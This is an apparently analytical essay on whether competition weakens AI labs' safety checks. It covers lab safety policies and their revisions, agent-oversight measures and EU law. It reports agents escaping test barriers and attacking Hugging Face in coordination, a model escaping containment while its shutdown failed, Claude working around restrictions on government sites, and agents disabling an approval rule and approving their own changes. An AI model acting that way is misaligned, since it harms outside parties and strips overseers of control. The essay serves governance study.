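Frontier laboratories fit the race models better than most companies do. They publish the rules under which they say they will slow down or stop. When one rewrites a rule, anyone can compare the old and new wording and read the company's reasons.

### What faster agents are worth

Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If a colleague needed 20 minutes to read one engineer's daily code in 2024, reading 45 times as much would take 15 hours. Anthropic's staff can't be reading all the code as they used to, so the company has to automate review, read selectively or let code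 through unread.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports less even results. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Agents that fail this often still need someone to check their work, though they would need less checking if their success rate kept rising at this pace.

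These figures show how much work the agents do, but not how much faster they would work with fewer checks. The best public figure for the overhead of a check comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which puts the computing needed for automated monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing it monitors. A laboratory with fixed computing capacity that monitored everything its models did would get about 17 percent less work from them than if it monitored nothing. OpenAI adds that the overhead varies a lot by type of work.

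### Shorter tests before release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities, compared with months previously. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the testing and linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and keep a competitive edge. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

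Both explanations could be true. Automated tests can replace some slow manual work, and a company in a hurry has more reason to accept the replacement before anyone knows what it misses. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days would have to find such capabilities much faster to be as good. OpenAI could show whether its short tests do this by running them on older models whose problems it already knows.

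This is the most direct report of a laboratory cutting back an existing check under competitive pressure, but the sources were anonymous and some may have known only part of the process. Testing a model before release also differs from supervising an agent at work, though a laboratory learns from those tests how closely it needs to watch a new model.

### OpenAI's rival clause

Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). These frameworks set out how each company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. One shared feature listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready.

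OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards should be.

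Under the framework, OpenAI could also adjust the level of safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, which limits how much its own safeguards can achieve.

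That reasoning is fairly strong for misuse, because refusing to help a criminal on OpenAI's model prevents less harm if a rival's model gives the same help. The reasoning is much weaker for agents that act on their own. An unsupervised agent inside OpenAI can damage other people's systems whether or not a rival supervises its agents, so OpenAI's supervision still prevents about as much harm as before. The clause doesn't distinguish between these cases. It applies to a whole capability area, and the framework's safeguards include those against a model that misbehaves without being asked to.

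The requirement to stay ahead of the rival limits how far safeguards could fall. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a careless rival at 30. The clause would let OpenAI drop no lower than 31. Two companies with such a clause could not drag each other down step by step, since neither could go below the other. But one developer without a clause could pull all the others down to just above its own level. The condition about overall risk should prevent most of that fall, although OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

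OpenAI can also take a rival's conduct into account in its ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, decides whether safeguards are sufficient, one of the four factors it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI does not have to announce separately that it considered this factor, but it does have to announce an adjustment made under the clause. Its August 2026 account of its new safeguards does not mention any such adjustment or name a competitor.

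### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy maintained a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains a weaker commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

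Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

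GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any safeguard already in place. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that the company is giving up hard barriers to release and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable, though he credits it with saying so openly instead of breaking the promise later.

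People disagree about how firm Anthropic's old promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic's employees had never described the commitment as depending on other companies, and that the policy read as unconditional. Both can be right, because a company can reserve the right to change a rule and still lead people to expect that it won't. Rivals or regulators may have relied on that expectation.

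The new policy promises to delay in some circumstances, depending on what competitors are doing. The promises cover only "highly capable" models, those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Anthropic's position | Its commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while the lead lasts |
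| Every competitor at that level has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | None, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row describes the situation in which a race is most dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader likewise takes fewer precautions as the follower gets closer. Anthropic's promises to match careful rivals instead encourage caution and could help sustain the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

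In July 2026 Anthropic also revised its definition of "highly capable". Under the new definition, a model does not count as having doubled the pace of progress if AI tools speed up research enormously but other obstacles keep overall progress steady. Anthropic said it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. The change could delay when Anthropic's promises apply, but the company's stated reason is unrelated to competition.

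The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. It describes its published safety goals as targets it will grade itself against, not hard commitments, so it could miss one without breaking the policy.

### What failed in the Hugging Face intrusion

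In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to see what they could do, which left the barriers around the test as the main protection. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models got past those barriers and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to attack that company.

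METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Supervision failed along with containment, since coordination on that scale should have given a monitor many chances to raise an alarm.

At the time, OpenAI's monitoring focused on models that its staff were using and on the largest training runs, which the company considered the riskiest because they combined capable models with access to sensitive systems. OpenAI acknowledged in August that this monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It did not say whether the hacking test was one of the runs left out.

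OpenAI seems to have ranked its work by risk and misjudged the risk of some of it. Nothing in its account suggests that it removed monitoring from these tests to save time, so the case resembles the outage at Amazon Web Services more than Uber's decision to remove an operator. Competition might still have led OpenAI to run such tests before the monitoring was ready, but its account contains no evidence either way. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, the Los Angeles Times reported.

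### The pauses

Laboratories tightened their controls repeatedly over the following months.

| 2026 | What prompted the change | What the laboratory did |
|---|---|---|
| July | The Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet |
| 7 August | Tests of Astra, an unreleased model | OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules |
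| Announced 18 August | The intrusion and the Astra tests | OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some training and held back its largest planned run |
| 20 September | A research model reached the internet | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October |
| 28 September | Researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI delayed the model's release |
| October | Claude's unintended actions on real websites | Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations |

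Two of these steps came from tests or staff warnings about a particular model rather than from an accident. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. It slowed work on the model because its framework required it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against unauthorized behaviour. Both decisions came after the Hugging Face intrusion, so that accident may have made OpenAI more willing to act on a warning.

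OpenAI continued some training and evaluation of Astra under the new security rules, even though its framework uses the word "halt". This may comply with the framework, because the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and because OpenAI had established only that Astra might be over the threshold. But in 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. In August 2026, when Astra may already have reached it, OpenAI was still promising an update that would extend the framework's safeguards across training.

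The August pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Detectors now continuously examine a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which review the model's actions and reasoning. The system pages staff for the most serious alerts. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Staff therefore need evidence to continue, whereas a developer at a permission prompt can let an agent proceed with one click.

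In another failure about a month after OpenAI announced those measures, a research model got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the mechanism for shutting it down failed. The public learned of the resulting pause in training on about 25 September, just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) describes the decision as coming hours after that disclosure. But OpenAI later said the pause had begun on 20 September, in which case the bad publicity from the disclosure cannot have caused it.

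On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce a structured, documented argument for safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was running frontier training without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That system addresses the control that had failed in September. The company now also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

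Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but still cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. This makes the tests safer but less realistic, so a model that behaves well in them might behave differently when it has internet access again.

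OpenAI tested new monitoring by replaying a small set of sessions in which another internal model had taken unwanted actions. The new monitoring caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. The replay could not show how well the monitoring handles misbehaviour that OpenAI has not yet seen.

### What the pauses cost

The two training pauses together lasted about 25 days. The delay was longer than that, because the largest planned run was still on hold when the August pause ended, and some Astra work had to wait until OpenAI moved it to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures beyond the estimate for monitoring.

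The delay to Astra itself seems to have been fairly short. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, at most five weeks after warning that the model might be Critical. Demand was so high that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A laboratory short of computers loses less by pausing training if it can use the freed computers to serve customers, but it is unclear whether OpenAI did this.

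The competitive harm from a pause depends on how far ahead a laboratory is at the time. A laboratory two months ahead of its nearest rival could stop for 25 days and still be ahead, while one with a two-week lead would fall behind. According to Siddiqui, Altman talked to staff in September about coordinating a pause with rival laboratories. Coordination would remove this problem but could attract antitrust suits.

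### Two resignations

Some people inside the laboratories thought these steps were inadequate. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

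Robinson's criticism carries some weight because his job required him to know how OpenAI tested its models. But his judgment of the company's whole culture is hard to check, and he does not identify a safeguard that OpenAI weakened or a competitor that made it do so. OpenAI's record supports the part of its reply about slowing down. The record does not establish whether staff could raise a concern and be heard before an accident, although the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that they sometimes could. Outside assessors now work inside the company under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and they may be able to answer that question better.

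### Whether rivals decided the matter

Anthropic's policy is the clearest document on this point because in it the company gives the expected conduct of rivals as its reason for withdrawing a promise. That supports the race hypothesis's claim about rivals. However, Anthropic gave up a commitment about the future. If GovAI is right that no existing safeguard became weaker, competition has changed what Anthropic will promise, but it has not been shown to have affected the company's existing checks.

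The policy also offers unusual evidence that competitors might jointly choose more safety than each would alone, since it lists Anthropic's own plans beside the measures Anthropic thinks everyone should adopt. The plans and recommendations differ little for models that could sabotage a laboratory's work, where Anthropic recommends restrictions, code review and monitoring and expects to meet that standard itself. They differ more for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that laboratories protect these models against the strongest attackers and restrict even their chief executives, but says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of such advanced AI. Weak supervision could also do the most damage at this stage, because agents would be doing much of the research.

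A company can say that it would be more careful if its rivals were, and never have to prove it. Anthropic has made this claim partly testable by promising to match careful competitors. If its competitors adopted strong safeguards for highly capable models and Anthropic did not follow, the claim would look like an excuse.

OpenAI's conduct is evidence against the simplest account of the race, in which no laboratory can stop unless the others do. It paused twice without any announced agreement that rivals would pause too. It also seems to have believed that pausing would put it at a competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post by Altman and others, reports that OpenAI said so and argued that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground. But OpenAI was also protecting itself, since the July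 intrusion had damaged its own systems and another could have done worse. Its willingness to pause after such an event is therefore weak evidence of what it would do about a danger that fell entirely on others.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would have paused for longer without competitors. Anthropic may eventually have to answer a similar question in public. It could judge that AI is imposing a high risk on the world and still go ahead, partly on the grounds that rivals' systems are dangerous anyway. Its policy would then require its risk report to compare its safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If that argument plays a major role, both its board and the trust that helps govern the company must approve the report.

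## Measures companies and tool makers can take

A company can protect its own checks on AI agents without a new law or a rival's agreement. Some of the evidence for the measures it could use comes from experiments and field records of ordinary work, but much of it consists of single cases and arguments.

### Error budgets

Software companies faced a conflict between speed and safety long before AI agents. Developers get credit for releasing features, while the engineers who keep a service running get credit for avoiding outages. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large services running), describes a rule that has both groups track the same number.

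1. Product managers set a reliability target, such as working 99.9 percent of the time.
2. A monitoring system measures how reliable the service actually is.
3. The amount of failure that the target allows is the error budget. Developers can release new versions while some of it remains.
4. When failures have used up the budget, releases stop and the team works on reliability.

A 99.9 percent availability target allows 43.2 minutes of failure in 30 days, as Google's *Availability Table* shows. If the online shop releases a faulty checkout page and nobody can buy anything for 30 minutes, that uses 69 percent of the month's budget. A second outage of 15 minutes uses up the rest, and releases stop. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) exempts security fixes and the most urgent repairs, and holds all other releases until the service is back within its target.

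Under the rule, a team that causes harm loses speed within weeks. This raises s, the share of a loss that the decision-maker bears, in the inequality for when a review is worthwhile. According to Google, developers whose budget is nearly gone push for more testing themselves, because another outage would stall their launch. A team with plenty of budget left can drop a check that seems useless and see what happens. The rule can therefore help teams tell wasteful checks from useful ones, as long as failures are fairly common and show up quickly.

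Error budgets work poorly for rare catastrophes. If agents caused one disaster in ten years, the budget would show no failures in 119 of 120 months, and after each of those months the company could move faster. The budget might miss even the disaster, because when a thief downloads customers' card details through a security hole, the service answers every request and the monitoring system counts each answer as a success. Google engineers writing for USENIX, a computing association, say that error budgets worked well for simple web services, but that privacy breaches and data loss need a budget of zero. A budget of zero gives no early warning, since the first failure exceeds it.

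The same engineers describe an outage in 2021. A program that trims services' computing allowances received wrong figures and scheduled a drastic cut to a critical service. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody received notice. The service could have stayed within its error budget throughout those weeks. Google now also searches for dangerous conditions before they cause failures, by asking when each automated action would be unsafe and what could trigger it under those conditions. The engineers say they have found hundreds of such scenarios, spending a few weeks on each system.

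Google's account is a case study of one company's practice and does not compare teams that had error budgets with teams that did not. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) surveyed 572 professionals, 46 percent of whom used reliability targets. Of those, 73 percent said that missing a target led to internal action, which could mean a halt to releases or just a meeting.

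Google (2018) warns that if developers keep writing code during a release freeze, the changes pile up and a series of broken releases almost inevitably follows. Agents would accumulate changes much faster, so a freeze probably has to limit what they write as well as what the company releases.

### Review by risk

People can't read everything agents produce, so a company can reserve human review for actions that are hard to undo, reach people outside the company or affect live systems.

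| Check | Agent actions |
|---|---|
| None beyond the sandbox | Reading files, editing a private copy of the code, running tests |
| Automated reviewer | Downloading a library, running an unfamiliar command, merging a small change to an internal tool |
| A person | Deleting data, emailing customers, moving money, changing access rights, altering a live system |

Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes a similar split, in which Claude handles style, catches bugs and adds tests, while people review legal questions and security-sensitive code. Anthropic also instructs its agents to run an automated security review of their code. The company expects to need people for fewer things as models improve. That may be right, but it makes each new model an occasion to drop a human check, and the company should first measure what the automated reviewer misses.

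Rules about which actions need approval have to be based on what an action can cause, which may not be obvious from the task. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) describes turning on auto-approve and asking an agent at Google to create a button. The agent clicked the new button itself and connected to an outdated email agent that had no safeguards, and fifty colleagues received false emails. A rule based on the task would have allowed this because creating a button sounds harmless, but a rule attached to the email tool would have stopped it. Boonstra's remedy was a system that verifies permission before an agent uses any tool.

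This example, with invented numbers, shows how much sorting could matter. The shop's agents produce 300 changes in a week, and its reviewers have 40 hours.

| Type of change | Number | Full review, each | Expected loss without review, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, access rights, customer data | 20 | 60 minutes | $5,000 |
| Ordinary features | 80 | 30 minutes | $200 |
| Wording and layout | 200 | 15 minutes | $5 |

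Fully reviewing every change would take 110 hours, but the reviewers have only 40. If they spread those hours evenly, each change gets 36 percent of the time it needs. If a full review catches 60 percent of harmful changes and a rushed one catches proportionally fewer, the reviewers prevent about $25,500 of an expected $117,000 in losses.

If they instead spend 20 hours on the riskiest 20 changes, they prevent $60,000 of harm. If a second person spends the other 20 hours reviewing those changes again, and the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, this would prevent another $24,000, compared with $4,800 from spending that time on half of the ordinary features. An automated reviewer that catches 30 percent of the harmful changes among the other 280 would prevent another $5,100.

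The result depends on sorting the changes correctly. If someone files two of the 20 riskiest changes as wording changes, only the automated reviewer checks them, and expected losses rise by $5,400, which is more than the automated reviewer saves on all 280 minor changes. The person who wants a change released should therefore not choose its category. The company also has to decide in advance what to do when there are more risky changes than reviewers have time to check. The safe choice is to make those changes wait.

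The evidence for matching review to risk is mainly cases like Anthropic's and Boonstra's. But in the closest experiment, Yan's participants blocked less overreach when they wrote their own rules than when they judged every action. These participants were not specialists, and a company's security staff might write better rules.

### Planted tests of attention

Reviewers who are sent the right changes may still not read them. To check, a company can have someone outside the review team write a faulty change, perhaps modelled on an old bug, and slip it into the ordinary queue. Software keeps the change from going live even if the reviewer approves it. The company records whether the reviewer caught the fault, then tells them it was a test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that a reviewer who misses a test could be given a break, a different task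 or retraining.

A useful estimate of how often reviewers catch faults requires many tests. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted faults, their true detection rate could plausibly be between 27 and 73 percent. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to 40 to 60 percent. A three-person team that plants a few faults a month would take a long time to notice a drop from 50 to 40 percent.

Mitchell and colleagues also list signs that are easier to collect, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. These signs are as ambiguous as the falling number of comments in Yu and colleagues' data. Planted faults are easier to interpret because the company knows what is wrong with each one. The company can also test an automated reviewer on the same faults before letting it replace a person.

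Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the tests without getting better at finding real faults. Reporting results only for whole teams, and basing the test faults on recent bugs, would reduce both problems.

Experimental evidence supports using planted tests to measure attention. Anthropic used them and found that paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands. The experiment did not test whether planted tests also improve attention. They may plausibly do so, because people miss more of what they rarely see and planted faults make faults more common.

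### Rotation and the loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at it. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation. As a machine does more of the work, its operator practises less and is poorly prepared to take over when it fails. A developer who no longer writes payment code may slowly lose the ability to spot errors in an agent's version.

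AI developers often use people's approval to train models. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and later overseers would have even less reason to look closely.

The evidence that people lose skills is stronger than the evidence for this feedback loop, which Mitchell and colleagues present only as a possibility. They cite studies in which AI users relied too much on the system or thought less critically. But some of those studies concern chatbots and essay writing, and they don't show how well software reviewers find faults after years of working with agents. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Rapid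 improvement could also make some lost skills less important, if agents stop making the mistakes people used those skills to catch.

Companies can rotate reviewers between checking agents' work and doing the same kind of work without AI, with regular breaks. This is meant to slow the loss of reviewers' skills. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, compares rotation to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot. Half a day a week of work without AI would take a tenth of a reviewer's working time.

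Moving reviewers between projects could backfire because, as Chen and Stratton found, people who already know the code do most reviews. Changing the kind of work reviewers do within a project avoids this. The case for rotation relies on reasoning and analogy, but a company could test it by giving half its reviewers the extra practice and comparing how many planted faults each half catches.

### Separate identities for agents

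At Bashi AI, where 71 approvals came from agents using the technical lead's account, nobody could tell from the records who had made the decisions. Manji recommends giving each agent its own account, but this is not enough on GitHub, where permission to open a pull request also allows an account to submit reviews. The company should also keep a list of people responsible for the code and require an approval from someone on it. Agents can still comment, but their approvals don't count toward this requirement. Only people should be able to change the rule.

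Written instructions are a poor substitute for enforcement by software. Manji's team had written 45 standing corrections for its agents. Software fully enforced three of them, and 35 existed only as text.

Conditional approvals need the same enforcement. Boonstra's team approves some changes on the condition that they pass their tests, which saves colleagues in distant time zones a 12-hour wait. Software can check whether tests pass, but it can't check a condition written in the text of an approval, like the two that went unmet at Bashi AI. Manji concludes that reviewers should request changes instead of approving with a condition.

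Bashi AI is a well-documented case of the problem, but the proposed remedy, giving agents separate identities, is still supported only by argument. Three days after the study period ended, the startup's agents were still using the lead's account. Separate identities also can't show whether the person who approved a change read it.

### Staged release and fast reversal

A staged release limits the damage from faults that the measures above fail to catch before release. At each stage, the shop compares the error rate among customers who have the new version with the rate among everyone else. Before the release starts, the shop also prepares a quick way to undo the change. Google calls this a "big red button" and advises planning one for every major rollout.

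If the faulty checkout page had reached only 1 percent of customers for 30 minutes, it would have done as much harm as 18 seconds of complete failure and used 0.7 percent of the monthly error budget instead of 69 percent.

Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* shows, from the company's own experience, why this matters when agents write most of the code. Honeycomb sells software for monitoring live systems. On its busiest weekdays, merged changes rose from about 30 to 74, and incidents rose roughly in proportion. The company now tries to make each failure easy to contain instead of holding the number of failures steady. A team that used 40 percent of its error budget at the old pace would use 99 percent at the new one if its incidents stayed as long and severe. To get back to 40 percent, it would have to cut the average harm per incident by about 60 percent.

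Honeycomb's record has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much a staged release or fast reversal reduces harm. Both measures work in a simple enough way that they almost certainly help with ordinary faults, but they help much less when the harm can't be reversed, as with a leak of private data.

### What tool makers control

As the switch to auto mode showed, a tool maker's default settings can affect far more people than any one company's policy. The seller who chooses those defaults profits from fewer interruptions, because customers dislike prompts and a seller that charges by usage earns nothing while an agent waits. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that keep them from relying too heavily on AI, so a careful tool maker could lose customers. A default that serves the seller's interests can still be a good one. Auto mode's reviewer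 caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers did, and a disaster would hurt Anthropic's sales. But the commercial motive is a reason for tool makers to publish how often a reviewer misses danger and how often it blocks harmless work, and to let outsiders check the figures. They could also make risky settings expire, so that someone who turns off every prompt for one job isn't still working without them a year later.

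Passi and Singh recommend that tool makers help users connect an agent's results to the steps behind them, for example by letting them click on part of an output to see how the agent produced it. They also want clear controls and guidance for limiting an agent before it starts. They advise against showing everyone everything, since an expert doing risky work may need detailed records, while a beginner may need alerts and a short summary.

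These recommendations draw on fieldwork in a biology laboratory. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its answer was close enough to pass, but the agent had used one fly's data for the whole group, which the researchers discovered only by checking its steps. A correct result can therefore be poor evidence that an agent worked correctly. Passi and Singh did not test whether their proposed features would help people notice such errors.

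### When a manager wants an exception

Nothing inside a company can stop a senior enough manager from waiving any of these measures, but good design can make exceptions harder to grant and easier to notice.

Even error budgets leave a lot of discretion. Each exception may be sensible, but a manager who wants to keep releasing can usually find one that applies. Google writes that the budgets work only if reliability engineers have the authority to stop launches, and that a team struggling to launch may choose a looser reliability target. In an example from Google Cloud, an outage pushes a service over its 30-day budget, but releases can continue if the engineers judge the problem rare enough or adequately fixed. That policy deliberately "errs on the side of development velocity". Thurgood's policy sends disputes to the chief technology officer, who may be under the same pressure to release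 as everyone else.

Software can enforce a rule more firmly than a policy document can, but only against people and agents who can't change the software. On 25 September, an agent at Bashi AI extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later another agent lifted it, and agents merged nine changes before restoring it that afternoon. In October, when the rule stayed on, every change to the main code had an approval, but agents had submitted the approvals for 71 of them. A rule that nobody can switch off may therefore lead people to approve changes without looking at them. A company that makes approval compulsory also needs planted tests to check whether reviewers are still examining the changes they approve.

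Each measure has its own easy way around it. The remedies in the next table are suggestions, not tested practices.

| Measure | Easy way around it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error budget | Loosen the target | Fix the target for the quarter |
| Review by risk | File a risky change as minor | Have someone else re-sort a random sample |
| Planted tests | Plant obvious faults | Let another department choose them |
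| Rotation | Cancel practice in busy weeks | Report the hours missed |
| Separate identities | Let an agent use a person's login | Require a physical key for approvals |
| Staged release | Shorten the stages | Build a minimum wait into the release software |

Passi and Singh recommend that companies name who can stop an agent, revoke its access or require it to redo its work, and give those people the time and training to do so. They also want teams to have a way to pass concerns upward, and companies to keep and audit records. Companies should also insist on access to the tool maker's logs before adopting an agent, and decide in advance what counts as an incident. These steps give someone other than the manager the power to object, but that person's career may still depend on the manager.

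A manager whose bonus depends on the number of pull requests will find reasons to make exceptions, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping output targets that discourage scrutiny. They also recommend that people who benefit from an approval not be allowed to give it. Amazon reportedly introduced its sign-off rule after outages, when managers had a fresh reason to accept delay. Such a rule is harder to maintain after a year without trouble.

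Emergencies will still require exceptions. A company can log each one with the name of the manager who granted it, the reason, an expiry date and a deadline for the skipped review. Naming the manager makes it harder for them to blame a developer if something goes wrong. The company can also use the log to check whether exceptions became more common after a rival's launch. But the log will restrain managers only if someone with power over them reads it. When the pressure comes from the chief executive, that reader has to be the board or someone outside the company.

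## Law, liability and insurance

A senior manager can waive a company's own rules but not the law, and the law also binds competitors. Law can change a race by setting a floor, a minimum level of checking that every competitor must keep, so that none of them gains by skipping the check. It can also impose liability, which makes a company pay for more of the harm it causes and so raises s, the share of a loss that the company bears.

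The online shop example shows how a floor works. The shop stopped reviewing changes because each review was worth $55 to it but cost $60, including $20 in sales lost to a faster competitor. If the competitor also has to review its changes, it loses its speed advantage and the shop keeps those sales. Each review then costs $40, so the shop would want to keep reviewing as long as it believed the competitor was obeying the rule.

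Liability can have the same effect without requiring any specific check. Suppose a shop faces no competition and bears 30 percent of each loss, while its customers bear the other 70 percent. The shop starts reviewing again once its share reaches 40 percent. To raise it that far, courts would have to make the shop repay only about one-seventh of its customers' losses, averaged over all failures, including those for which nobody sues.

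A minimum safety requirement can be too strict or too weak. In Tsoy's model, such a requirement raises safety spending whether it applies to the provider of a language model or to the companies using it, but a strict one cuts profits and may drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy contrasts this with a simpler model by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak safety rules backfire.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

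The general duty of human oversight in the EU's AI Act of 2024 applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the companies that develop these systems (providers) to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

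The European Commission's *Article 26* places a matching duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to approve every action. The Act comes closest to that for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though police and border authorities may be exempt.

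These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company that puts a system on the EU market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design, which gives companies a reason to launch early. Agent makers update their products so often that the exemption may not last long, depending on which updates count as significant.

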